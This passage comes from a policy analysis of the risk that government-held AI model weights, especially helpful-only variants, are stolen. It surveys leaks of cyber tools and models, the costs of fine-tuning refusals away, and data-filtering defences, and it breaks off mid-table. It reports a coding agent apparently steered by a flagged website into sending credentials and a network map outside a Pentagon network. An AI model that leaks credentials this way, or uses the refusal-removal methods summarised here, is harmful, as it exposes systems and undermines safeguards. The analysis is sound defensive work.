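These figures cover a very broad population, including small manufacturers that will never handle a language model. They are poor evidence about Microsoft or OpenAI, which have large security teams, but are more relevant to the small integrators and subcontractors that might install a model, adapt it or maintain the machines it runs on.

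### Breaches that nobody noticed

Two incidents that became public in October 2026, neither involving model weights, suggest that defence organisations can take a long time to notice a breach.

In the first, an Accenture contractor connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026). Several intelligence agencies used the system, which held CUI and ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. NIPRNet has heavy security but connects to the internet. The contractor wanted the agent to write code and set up cloud servers, and gave it a login with administrative access. The agent worked on the network for two months.

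During that time it appears to have sent passwords, login credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had flagged the site as high risk because of a flaw that could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. WIRED's sources also said that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government, despite the 72-hour rule. Accenture replied that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, but did not say who conducted it. The Defense Department would not comment, so the account depends on unnamed sources.

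If this account is accurate, the controls failed to stop one person from giving outside software free access to a sensitive system. A thief would also want the credentials and map to begin stealing weights. The 72-hour rule can't help until somebody notices an incident and recognises that it should be reported.

The second incident was a breach of defence personnel data that exposed about 3 million people and went undetected for months (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon, FBI personnel-data breaches raise questions*).

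Stealing personnel records requires moving far less data than stealing a leading model. If each person's record were 10 kilobytes, 3 million records would total 30 gigabytes, or about 1% of a three-terabyte weights file. A monitoring system that missed the theft of the records might still detect the theft of the weights. But an intruder who goes undetected for long enough can transfer the weights slowly. An intruder who had reached the weights on a network connected to the internet could copy a four-terabyte model, compressed roughly sixfold, in about two months at 1 megabit per second.

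### Where a government site may be safer

Classified government facilities are better protected than NIPRNet. They have armed guards, restrictions on phones and portable drives, and networks cut off from the internet. Investigators look into employees' finances and foreign contacts before granting a clearance. AI companies hire quickly and need many of their researchers to work with models every day, usually without a security clearance. Thiergart estimates that in 2025 most leading developers were only beginning to meet RAND's standard for security against crime syndicates and insiders, which makes the comparison more favourable to the government. Congress modelled the strictest requirements in Section 1513 on the protections for national security systems, so it apparently thinks well of them.

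The argument is most convincing for a place like Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has long experience guarding nuclear secrets and runs o3 on a single supercomputer. It is also plausible for a cloud region at Impact Level 6, but weaker because the provider may run the same model at several sites and has to maintain a larger system. The argument is stronger if the provider restricts administrators' access to the weights as carefully as users' access to documents.

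The same argument is hard to make for a contractor's unclassified office, because the company may have assessed its own security and its staff may not hold clearances. A cloud service with FedRAMP High or Impact Level 5 authorisation is likely to be better protected than that office, but the authorisation does not show that it is safer than the developer's own servers, which may be part of the same commercial cloud. A vehicle or drone near a battlefield lacks the walls and guards that protect a classified building, even if its software is approved to handle secrets.

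Outsiders can't check these judgements properly, because the government does not publish detailed inspection results for classified systems. Years of practice in protecting documents may also leave a site poorly prepared to protect model weights. For example, an administrator who would never be allowed to print a thousand secret reports might have routine access to the disk that holds the model.

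A secure government site offers the clearest advantage if the developer delivers an ordinary model and cleared staff at the site train it to refuse less. The new variant then never has to exist on the developer's machines or travel between sites, though a thief could still try to steal any helpful-only version the developer keeps for its own tests.

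## What past leaks of cyber tools and AI models show

Nobody has publicly reported that a government agency or contractor lost the weights of a restricted AI model. But agencies and contractors have lost hacking tools, including some of their most closely guarded ones, and models that two AI companies shared with selected users have appeared on public websites. These leaks are the closest precedents for a leak of helpful-only weights.

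### Weight theft up to December 2026

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. That holds for leading language models, but at least one smaller company had already had a model stolen. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI-written stories and anime-style images, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. People were soon sharing its image model as a torrent, which lets users copy large files directly from each other's computers. The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so the thief gained little that was dangerous.

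The closest case since then is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6 the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. In its first notice, it reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On November 9 it announced that the breach had affected "secrets [passwords and keys], datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

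The meaning of "incomplete model" is unclear. In *警惕AI資安風險*, 林 (2026) describes the weights as incomplete, which could mean fragments of finished files. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 杨 (2026) calls them unfinished, which suggests models still in training. Under either reading, no complete copy of a leading model leaked.

The thieves who broke into Fireworks were probably not looking for weights. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a criminal group that wanted money. Fireworks linked the break-ins to "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen such thefts run up charges of more than $100,000 in one day. A criminal who can make money that quickly from stolen access has little reason to spend weeks moving terabytes of weights.

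In the second break-in, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, they went through the company to reach those machines and run their own job there. Attackers could steal a model the same way from a contractor that rents its servers.

News reports sometimes describe a model as leaked when outsiders have only gained access to it, without obtaining its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an outside group got into Mythos by guessing where Anthropic had put it online.

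As of early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that anyone had stolen the complete weights of a leading language model from a developer or a government.

### EternalBlue

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. The NSA built one called EternalBlue around a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an operator take over a vulnerable computer over a network without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw.

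In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The newest files in its first batch dated from 2013, so someone may have copied them three years before the public heard of the loss. In March 2017 Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that another of the NSA tools, EternalBlue, exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

On May 12 the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England's National Health Service. The United States later charged a North Korean programmer. NotPetya followed in June. It began in Ukraine, spread to companies such as the shipping line Maersk, and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers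 over NotPetya and other attacks. Two hostile governments had therefore used an American tool in attacks within 11 weeks of its publication.

Nobody has publicly established how the tools left the NSA. Reuters reported in 2016 that investigators were considering whether an operator had left them on a remote computer by mistake. Suspicion also fell on Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken classified material home for about two decades. Investigators seized around 50 terabytes of data from him, not all of it classified. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and received nine years in prison, but prosecutors never accused him of passing anything to the Shadow Brokers.

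Martin's case is relevant to model weights even if he had no part in the EternalBlue leak. The fifty terabytes he collected could hold a dozen four-terabyte models, and he collected them while holding a clearance and working at some of the most secure sites in the country. However, he had many years to do it, and a thief who wants a current model would have to work faster.

### Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a collection it called Vault 7, which described the CIA's tools for breaking into phones, computers and televisions. The first batch held 8,761 documents and files from what WikiLeaks called an isolated, high-security network inside the agency. A federal jury in New York later convicted Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had helped write such tools.

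Schulte had fallen out with colleagues, and his managers removed some of his administrator privileges in April 2016. He got around the restriction, copied backup files from the development network and deleted logs of his activity. He then sent the material to WikiLeaks. His first trial ended in 2020 with the jury deadlocked on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, a term that also covered possession of child sexual abuse images.

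The CIA did not notice the loss of its files for almost a year. Its task force concluded in October 2017 that the agency learned of the loss only from WikiLeaks' announcement. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the files without publishing them, the agency might still not have known. Staff shared administrator passwords, the network had no effective controls on removable drives, and nobody monitored what users did on it.

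Because the network had not kept proper logs, the task force could say only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The low figure is enough for a small language model, and the high figure is enough for eight copies of a four-terabyte model.

The publication of the CIA documents did less visible harm than EternalBlue. WikiLeaks held back most of the working code at first, and technology companies used the documents to find and repair flaws. Cisco, for example, found one in more than 300 models of its network switches. Prosecutors still said the leak did immediate and severe damage to the CIA's intelligence gathering, because foreign targets could now recognise the agency's methods.

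Schulte's theft is a reason to doubt that a classified site would protect weights better than a company would. The CIA had clearances, guards and an isolated network, but it had set up the development network to be convenient for the people who built the tools. An agency team that adapts a model to refuse less will probably need similar freedom to copy files and test versions.

### The Trenchant exploits

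Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, writes exploits for the US government and a few allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, according to a February 2026 Justice Department press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The broker advertises the Russian government as one of its customers.

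Williams was about as thoroughly vetted as a contractor's employee can be. Lawfare reports that he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* reports that he had full access to the company's secure networks and took the exploits out on a portable hard drive.

The sales began in 2022. By October 2024 Trenchant knew that one of its products had reached an unauthorised broker, and it put Williams in charge of the investigation. A developer who lost his job believes Williams framed him. In July 2025 Williams told the FBI he thought someone with authorised access might steal from the secure network by downloading the files to a phone or an external drive. He confessed the next month, when agents showed him their evidence, according to *Ex-L3Harris Executive Charged with Selling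 Cyber Exploits to Russia*.

The theft went undiscovered for about two years, and Williams wasn't identified as the thief for about three. The broker had promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. His employer lost $35 million. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker on the day a judge sent Williams to prison, but sanctions can't recover the stolen code.

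Williams told the FBI he had already recognised some of the code he sold in use by a South Korean broker, to whom he had not sold it. Researchers at Google also found a set of iPhone hacking tools, named Coruna, being used in attacks around the world during 2025. Trenchant's parent company probably built the tools, and both Russian spies and Chinese criminals ended up with them, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*.

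Williams may have been the source of the Coruna leak, but this is unconfirmed. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, writes that a Trenchant employee seems to have sold it, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built 'Coruna' iPhone Hacking Toolkit* is more cautious and says it remains unclear how the toolkit got out. If someone other than Williams leaked the tools, the company had a second leak.

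Of the three government cases, this one most resembles the theft of a helpful-only model from a contractor. Trenchant was a specialist firm with a product for a handful of approved buyers, and the thief was a senior employee motivated more by money than by ideology. His job already gave him access to the network, so he didn't have to break through its defences.

### LLaMA and Mistral

Two language models have leaked from people who were authorized to have them. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied for access. On March 3, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, with little effect. It did not announce which recipient was responsible, and may never have found out.

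LLaMA was trained only to predict text, so it had no trained refusals to remove, but it was also bad at following instructions. Within two weeks a programmer had a version running on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 training the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, using example answers from an OpenAI model. The Stanford team had legitimate access to LLaMA, but people with a leaked copy could use the same method.

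Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to complain that its leaked LLaMA model could help people commit fraud or write malware. Nobody has publicly traced a major crime to the leaked model. That July, Meta let anyone download its successor, Llama 2, which made the leaked copies largely irrelevant.

The second leak came in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Other users noticed that it answered test questions much like an unreleased model from Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He called it an old model that the company had distributed quite openly.

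The leaked file was a compressed version with a watermark in it. The watermark didn't prevent the leak, and Mensch didn't explain whether it had led Mistral to the customer. Hobbyists soon converted the file back to a standard format and trained their own variants from it. Mistral made no serious attempt to have the model removed.

Both models were small by the standards of 2026. The largest LLaMA took up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the largest Miqu file about 50. At 1 gigabit per second, that LLaMA file would take 17 minutes to send, and a four-terabyte model almost nine hours. No one has reported an intrusion in either leak. Recipients already had the complete files on their own machines, and in each case one of them shared a copy.

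An agency that gives weights to several contractors would be in a somewhat similar position to Meta and Mistral. But Meta shared LLaMA with many academics who had no security clearances and faced little punishment for leaking it, while a contractor's employee who published a helpful-only model could lose a career and might go to prison. Those penalties would deter a prankster or an enthusiast much more than they deterred Williams.

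### How weights differ from exploits

A thief can make a perfect copy of an exploit or a weights file, and the owner cannot recall the copy. Exploits and weights differ in other ways, some of which make the theft of weights more worrying.

| | Exploit | Model weights | Effect on the risk from stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repair** | The software's maker can patch the flaw | No patch reaches the stolen copy | Raises it |
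| **Uses** | Breaks into particular software | Helps with many kinds of work, including crime | Raises it |
| **Size** | Usually megabytes or less | Up to several terabytes | Lowers it |
| **Equipment** | An ordinary computer | Costly servers for the largest models | Lowers it |
| **Exposure in use** | Victims may capture a copy | The file stays on the user's servers | Lowers it before a theft, but makes the theft harder to detect |
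| **Ageing** | Can become useless once people install a patch | Keeps working but falls behind newer models | Depends on what the thief wants |

The most important of these differences is that a vendor can patch the flaw a leaked cyber tool exploits, but a developer cannot patch stolen model weights. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue two months before WannaCry, and the damage would have been much greater if it hadn't. Many organisations had not installed the patch, and a flaw can stay useful to attackers for years after a patch is released. But each computer that had the patch was safe from that exploit. If a developer improves the refusals in its next model, the stolen copy does not change. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could distribute an unrestricted version "at scale".

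Defenders can still guard against some misuse of a stolen model. If criminals use it to find software flaws, the software's makers can patch them. If someone uses it to plan a biological attack, screening DNA orders may stop them from getting the materials. Bengio and colleagues list screening among several measures that make society more resilient to AI misuse, but found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against it. These measures are also slower and more scattered than a single Microsoft patch, because each covers a different kind of misuse.

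A zero-day, an exploit for a flaw that nobody else knows about, is valuable because it has no substitute. Williams could sell a few components for millions, and the Russian broker also agreed to pay him for continuing support, since an exploit may need work whenever its target changes. A stolen model needs no such support, and its wide range of uses will attract more kinds of buyer, though competition from open-weight models may keep its price down, as Banerjee suggested.

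The size of the model file and the equipment needed to run it clearly help the defender, but mostly against small-scale criminals, since a foreign intelligence service can afford the servers. How much the size helps also depends on how the thief gets the file out. Williams used a portable drive, and drives that hold several terabytes fit in a pocket.

Using an exploit can also reveal it to the target. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec suggested that the group might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. An agency can use a language model for years without sending its weights to an opponent, who could only imitate the model's answers.

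After a theft, though, the same property helps the thief avoid detection. Williams recognised his own code when it turned up with another broker, and Google could analyse Coruna because attackers had sent it to people's phones. A stolen model would stay on the thief's servers, and its owner would see only a convincing email or a new piece of malware, which could have come from a dozen other models or from a person. An agency might therefore take longer to discover that its weights had been stolen than the CIA took to discover its own loss, particularly if the thief was a state that did not want to publicise the theft.

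### Why the cases give no rate of theft

The government leaks are good evidence that vetted people at secure organisations sometimes take files they are supposed to protect. Schulte, Martin and Williams had all passed background checks. The Mistral leak shows that a customer can lose a developer's model even if the developer's own security is not breached. An agency that plans to share helpful-only weights can't reasonably treat a clearance or a contract as sufficient protection.

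Past leaks do not show how often weights will escape. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how many sites hold restricted exploits or models, for how long, and how many have lost any. Governments keep the number of sites secret, and the known number of losses is certainly too low because it leaves out undetected and classified thefts.

The known cases are also an unusual sample, and may make insiders look like a larger share of the problem than they are. The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks wanted publicity, and Williams appeared in open court. A foreign intelligence service that broke in over a network would have avoided both publicity and court.

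Nor does the absence of a confirmed theft of leading models mean very much. Suppose that *n* sites have each held such a model for *t* years without a loss, and that each has the same independent chance *p* of losing a copy in any year. The chance of seeing no losses at all is:

(1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

This chance stays above 5% for ten sites over two years if *p* is below about 14%. By the usual statistical standard, a clean record of that length would be compatible with a yearly risk per site anywhere from almost nothing to about 14%. If only half of thefts became public, the upper limit would rise to about 28%. The numbers of sites and years are invented because no public count exists. But the real record for leading models in government hands can't be much longer than two years. OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos only in May 2025.

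Leaks of exploits can't make up for the lack of evidence about AI models. Intelligence agencies have kept exploits for decades, but outsiders can't see that record. Exploits are also much easier to carry away than a leading model, so the rate at which they leak would probably overstate the danger from casual thieves. It might understate the danger from states, which have few better targets than a model that can do skilled work in many fields at once.

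## What a thief gains from a model without refusals

Most published evidence suggests that a thief can train the refusals out of an ordinary model, which would make a stolen helpful-only model worth very little more than a stolen ordinary one.

### How cheaply refusals come out

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo the safeguards in any model. They think an attack of several thousand training steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Thousands of open-weight models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already online.

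Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Developers of these defences often report that a model withstood training on thousands of examples, but when other teams attacked the models, the best defences held for only several hundred steps. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) hardened three copies of an 8-billion-weight model against one method of removing refusals. The copies resisted that method well, but after a different method was used, all three refused at most a fifth of the questions at the first check.

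Most of this work used fairly small models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for giving different users different levels of access, cites a 2024 experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight model for under $200 of computing. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to the blogger Tunguz, forty times as many. If the cost grew in proportion, it would be about $8,000. The true cost could be much higher or lower, but a group able to steal such a model could presumably afford it.

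### What a ready-made file saves a weaker thief

Even when removing an AI model's safeguards is cheap, someone who doesn't know how can fail. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight releases, separates sophisticated users, who can remove safeguards, from opportunists, some of whom give up. On that assumption, safeguards can be worth including even though skilled users can remove them. The argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured how many opportunists give up.

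However, few opportunists could steal several terabytes from a guarded network. Someone who can probably knows how to remove refusals, or knows someone who does. If the thief publishes the weights, one volunteer can remove the refusals for everyone, much as hobbyists soon trained their own variants of the leaked Mistral model.

The missing refusals help most when the weights reach a small group that can't easily get technical help, such as a criminal gang that buys a copy from a contractor's employee or a militia that captures a computer from a vehicle. A helpful-only model would answer their questions on the first day. To remove the refusals from an ordinary model, they would need an engineer they trust and probably more hardware, because training a very large model usually takes more memory than running it. This would probably take a competent team days or weeks. A gang without such an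 engineer might take so long that a better open-weight model came out first, and then the stolen one would hardly be worth fixing. Removing refusals is also getting easier, since open-weight models can now do some of the engineering.

### Damage from crude removal

Removing refusals can harm the rest of the model. In another experiment, Proud and Fram removed the refusals from five copies of the 8-billion-weight model that carried a defence meant to mislead anyone who tried to do so. The stripped copies correctly answered between 0% and 46% of a set of harmless questions about films, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. They could still nearly always rank the right answer first in a list of four, so they had kept much of the knowledge. A thief who also tried to recover the knowledge might have got more of it back.

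Removing a model's refusals can also damage its abilities, and an unskilled thief may not notice. If the model answers a question about a virus badly, the removal may have damaged it, it may never have learned the answer, or some of its refusal training may still be in effect. A person with no training in virology can't tell which of these is the cause.

A developer can make a cleaner helpful-only model than an outsider can, because it has the original training data and a large set of tests. OpenAI's helpful-only Astra did about as well on biology tests as the ordinary version, while EdgeRunner's edited model still refused some questions. A thief who takes the developer's helpful-only weights gets the benefit of that work. This helps an amateur, but it adds little for an intelligence service, which can try several ways of removing refusals and test the results.

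### Knowledge that the ordinary file lacks

The objection is much weaker if the ordinary model never learned the dangerous material. Some developers filter such text out of the training data. If the public version of a model is trained on filtered data and the government's version on the full collection, a thief who steals the public version can remove every refusal and still lack the dangerous knowledge in the government's version.

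O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the main experiment on filtering dangerous biology out of training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen", which removed about 8% of the main collection. A less strict version passed some of the suspicious documents to a small AI classifier, which decided which to keep. Filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about viruses and laboratory methods, which served as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

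The researchers then imitated a thief by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Safeguards that other researchers had added to already trained models failed more than ten times sooner. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. A determined thief could afford to train for much longer, and the experiment doesn't establish how long it would take to overcome the resistance.

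Filtering training data may work even better for larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the ratio was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models trained with word-level filtering did about as well as guessing. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, although leading models are more than a thousand times larger than the ones tested.

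Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a less comforting result when they also filtered medical text out of the training data. Their filtered model, with one billion weights, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They then tried adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement about twentyfold, to about 2.1 million tokens, with little effect on the model's other abilities. But 2.1 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training.

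The two studies of filtering used different tests, so their figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens don't necessarily conflict. Glarou and Jaggi, who found the smaller figure, measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, and a model can improve at that quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, and facts probably take longer to learn. The factual test is closer to what a thief wants, but its larger figure is not a guarantee.

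A thief can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant passage from a scientific paper, the models answered questions about it well. One kind of additional training blocked this, but no defence the team tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passages. Someone who doesn't know the subject would have trouble finding the right passages. Casper and colleagues think a model ignorant of the subject would probably search poorly too, but they know of no direct test on large models.

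Removing the knowledge after training works less well than filtering. Proud and Fram looked for a method that would remove one skill, keep it from returning under attack and leave related skills intact. They tested harmless stand-ins, such as geography facts and the programming language Perl, in models of up to 8 billion weights. No method met all three conditions. Where they had removed Perl cleanly, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability.

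It is unclear how far this applies to the models companies sell today. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering but do not explain precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Casper and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering proved ineffective. They think filtering works for whole scientific fields but poorly for narrow topics, and they consider it an open question whether it works for skills like hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The original objection, that the knowledge is there once the refusals are gone, therefore probably still holds for many ordinary models.

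### One training run, several versions

Until recently, a developer that wanted a filtered public model and an unfiltered government one would have needed two very expensive training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both from one run. The method adds small blocks of weights to a model, one for each sensitive field. During training, text about virology always updates the virology block but updates the rest of the model only part of the time, so the block stores most of what the model learns about virology. Deleting the block after training removes much of that knowledge.

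The researchers tested this method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model of 800 million weights. One training run produced five versions that behaved much like five separately filtered models, and the deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as in those models. The results were similar in models of up to 5 billion weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a similar technique removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and damaged its other knowledge less than filtering did.

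Developers could use these methods to give a dangerous ability only to customers who need it, but a thief would then have a strong reason to target those customers. If a weapons laboratory held the version with the nuclear physics block and the public version lacked it, removing refusals from the public version would not make it equivalent to the laboratory's. If the developer switches a block off instead of deleting it, a thief who has the whole file can switch it back on.

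No developer appears to have announced that it supplies governments in this way. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method on a leading model, and they don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation. But two of them work at Anthropic, so at least one supplier of government models employs people studying the idea.

### Military training and secrets in the weights

A government variant may also have abilities that the public version lacks. Claude Gov's skill with languages and intelligence documents would save a foreign intelligence service some work, although the service presumably has its own analysts and documents.

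Classified training data would be a more serious loss, because a thief who has the weights can spend months prompting the model for memorised passages, with nobody counting the requests or blocking the answers. A foreign army could also study a stolen military model in private to find inputs that mislead it, then use those inputs against the copies still in service.

These losses have little to do with refusals. A military model with every refusal intact would expose the same secrets, because the thief could remove the refusals first. But an agency that commissions looser refusals may well order training on secret material at the same time, so the same model is often likely to have both.

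### Dividing the extra harm

A short calculation separates the danger of a loosened file from the danger of careless custody. Let P_O be the chance that someone steals the ordinary file in a given year, and H_O the harm to expect if that happens. Let P_L and H_L be the same quantities for the loosened file. The extra expected harm from holding the loosened file is:

P_L × H_L − P_O × H_O = P_L(H_L − H_O) + (P_L − P_O)H_O

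The first term on the right is the part due to loosening, and the second is the part due to weaker custody, for instance because the loosened file goes to more sites.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P_O is 2%, P_L is 5%, H_O is 90 and H_L is 100, with harm in arbitrary units. The ordinary file is nearly as harmful as the loosened one because the thief can remove its refusals. The total is then 3.2, of which loosening contributes 0.5 and weaker custody 2.7. The table repeats the calculation with lower values of H_O and everything else unchanged.

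| Situation | H_O | Extra expected harm | From loosening | From weaker custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled thief, ordinary model with full knowledge | 90 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Unskilled thief, ordinary model with full knowledge | 50 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary model trained on filtered data | 20 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

An agency deciding what to fix can compare how much each change would lower the loosened file's expected harm, which is 5.0 in every row. In the first situation, swapping it for the ordinary file at the same site lowers the harm only to 4.5, while moving it to a site as safe as the ordinary file's lowers the harm to 2.0. With filtered data, the swap is better because it lowers the harm to 1.0, while the move still lowers it to 2.0.

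The move saves 3.0 in the filtered case, even though the table assigns only 0.6 to custody. Most of the harm in that case requires both a dangerous file and a weak site, so either fix would prevent it. The formula assigns all of this shared harm to loosening, but it could also be written to assign it to custody. The total and the saving from each fix would be the same.

### What open-weight models already offer

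This calculation should count only harm the thief couldn't have done without the stolen model. A criminal who wants a model that doesn't refuse can often download one. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises an October 2026 study of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on its page *Open-weight models*. The model worked backwards from Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received and produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

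If an open-weight model would let the thief do 60 of the 100 units of harm, the first row of the table changes to H_O = 30 and H_L = 40. Loosening still contributes 0.5, but the custody part drops from 2.7 to 0.9. Good open-weight models therefore make any file less valuable to steal, and they reduce the value of the ordinary file by a larger proportion.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of four months since January. The gap is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found GLM-5.3 comparable to the closed models of six to seven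 months before. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The shorter estimates may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. The gap was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions, perhaps because developers can prepare for a public test. All these estimates also use closed models that companies have released or at least described, so a thief who steals an unreleased model would start with a longer lead.

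### Distillation instead of theft

A rival company can acquire part of a model's ability by training its own model on the other's answers, without stealing the weights. The Chinese companies in the warning Kelley reported are an example.

A rival can distill a model without an intruder or a recruited employee, and can continue after the developer closes some of the rival's accounts. It also ends up with a model it can keep improving. But it must already have a capable model and the computing power to train it, which rules out most criminals. The copy also has gaps wherever the original refused to answer.

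A distiller could fill some of those gaps by getting into the account of a user with wider permissions, but only until the developer noticed and closed it. A thief with stolen helpful-only weights could collect as many answers as the hardware allowed and use them to train small models that run on cheap machines. Those models would not have been trained to refuse either, and they could circulate long after the thief stopped using the original.

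A Chinese AI company that mainly wants to keep up in coding or mathematics would probably do better to distill a model than to steal one. Theft makes more sense for someone who wants the complete model at once, wants the material an ordinary model withholds, or can't train a model at all.

### Why a stolen model's lead shrinks

Open-weight models keep improving after a theft, so the thief's advantage lasts roughly as long as they take to catch up with the stolen model, minus the time needed to get the weights out and running. If open-weight models are three months behind and the thief needs one month, the advantage lasts two months. Brown and colleagues modelled a six-month theft in which compressed weights leave a server as text. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models would have caught up before that theft was complete.

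Government copies are often older than the models sold to the public, because testing and installing a model on a classified network takes time. OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos in May 2025. Even if open-weight models were ten months behind then, they had matched o3 by the spring of 2026, so a thief who took o3's weights today would gain almost nothing in general ability.

The danger does not fade in the same way. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen will explain it equally well in five years, but by then other models will probably be able to do the same, so a terrorist could find out without the stolen one. The model's hacking ability becomes less useful sooner, because software makers fix flaws and defenders use newer models to look for more.

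Classified information and knowledge that every public developer filters out keep their value for longer, because they remain secret whatever happens to open-weight models. An unreleased model is worth most immediately after the theft. Banerjee imagines a state stealing one that speeds up AI research fivefold and using it to catch up. The lead from the stolen model would then shrink, but the state might have built something better in the meantime.

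### The hardware needed to run it

Weights are of little use without enough chips to run them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that people who run their own model avoid the service fee but must pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking the results.

Developers don't usually publish the size of their leading closed models, so Kimi K3 serves as a stand-in. The memory its weights need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The table adds 20% for the model's working memory and assumes servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and the older H100 has 80.

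| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Memory needed | B300 servers | H100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
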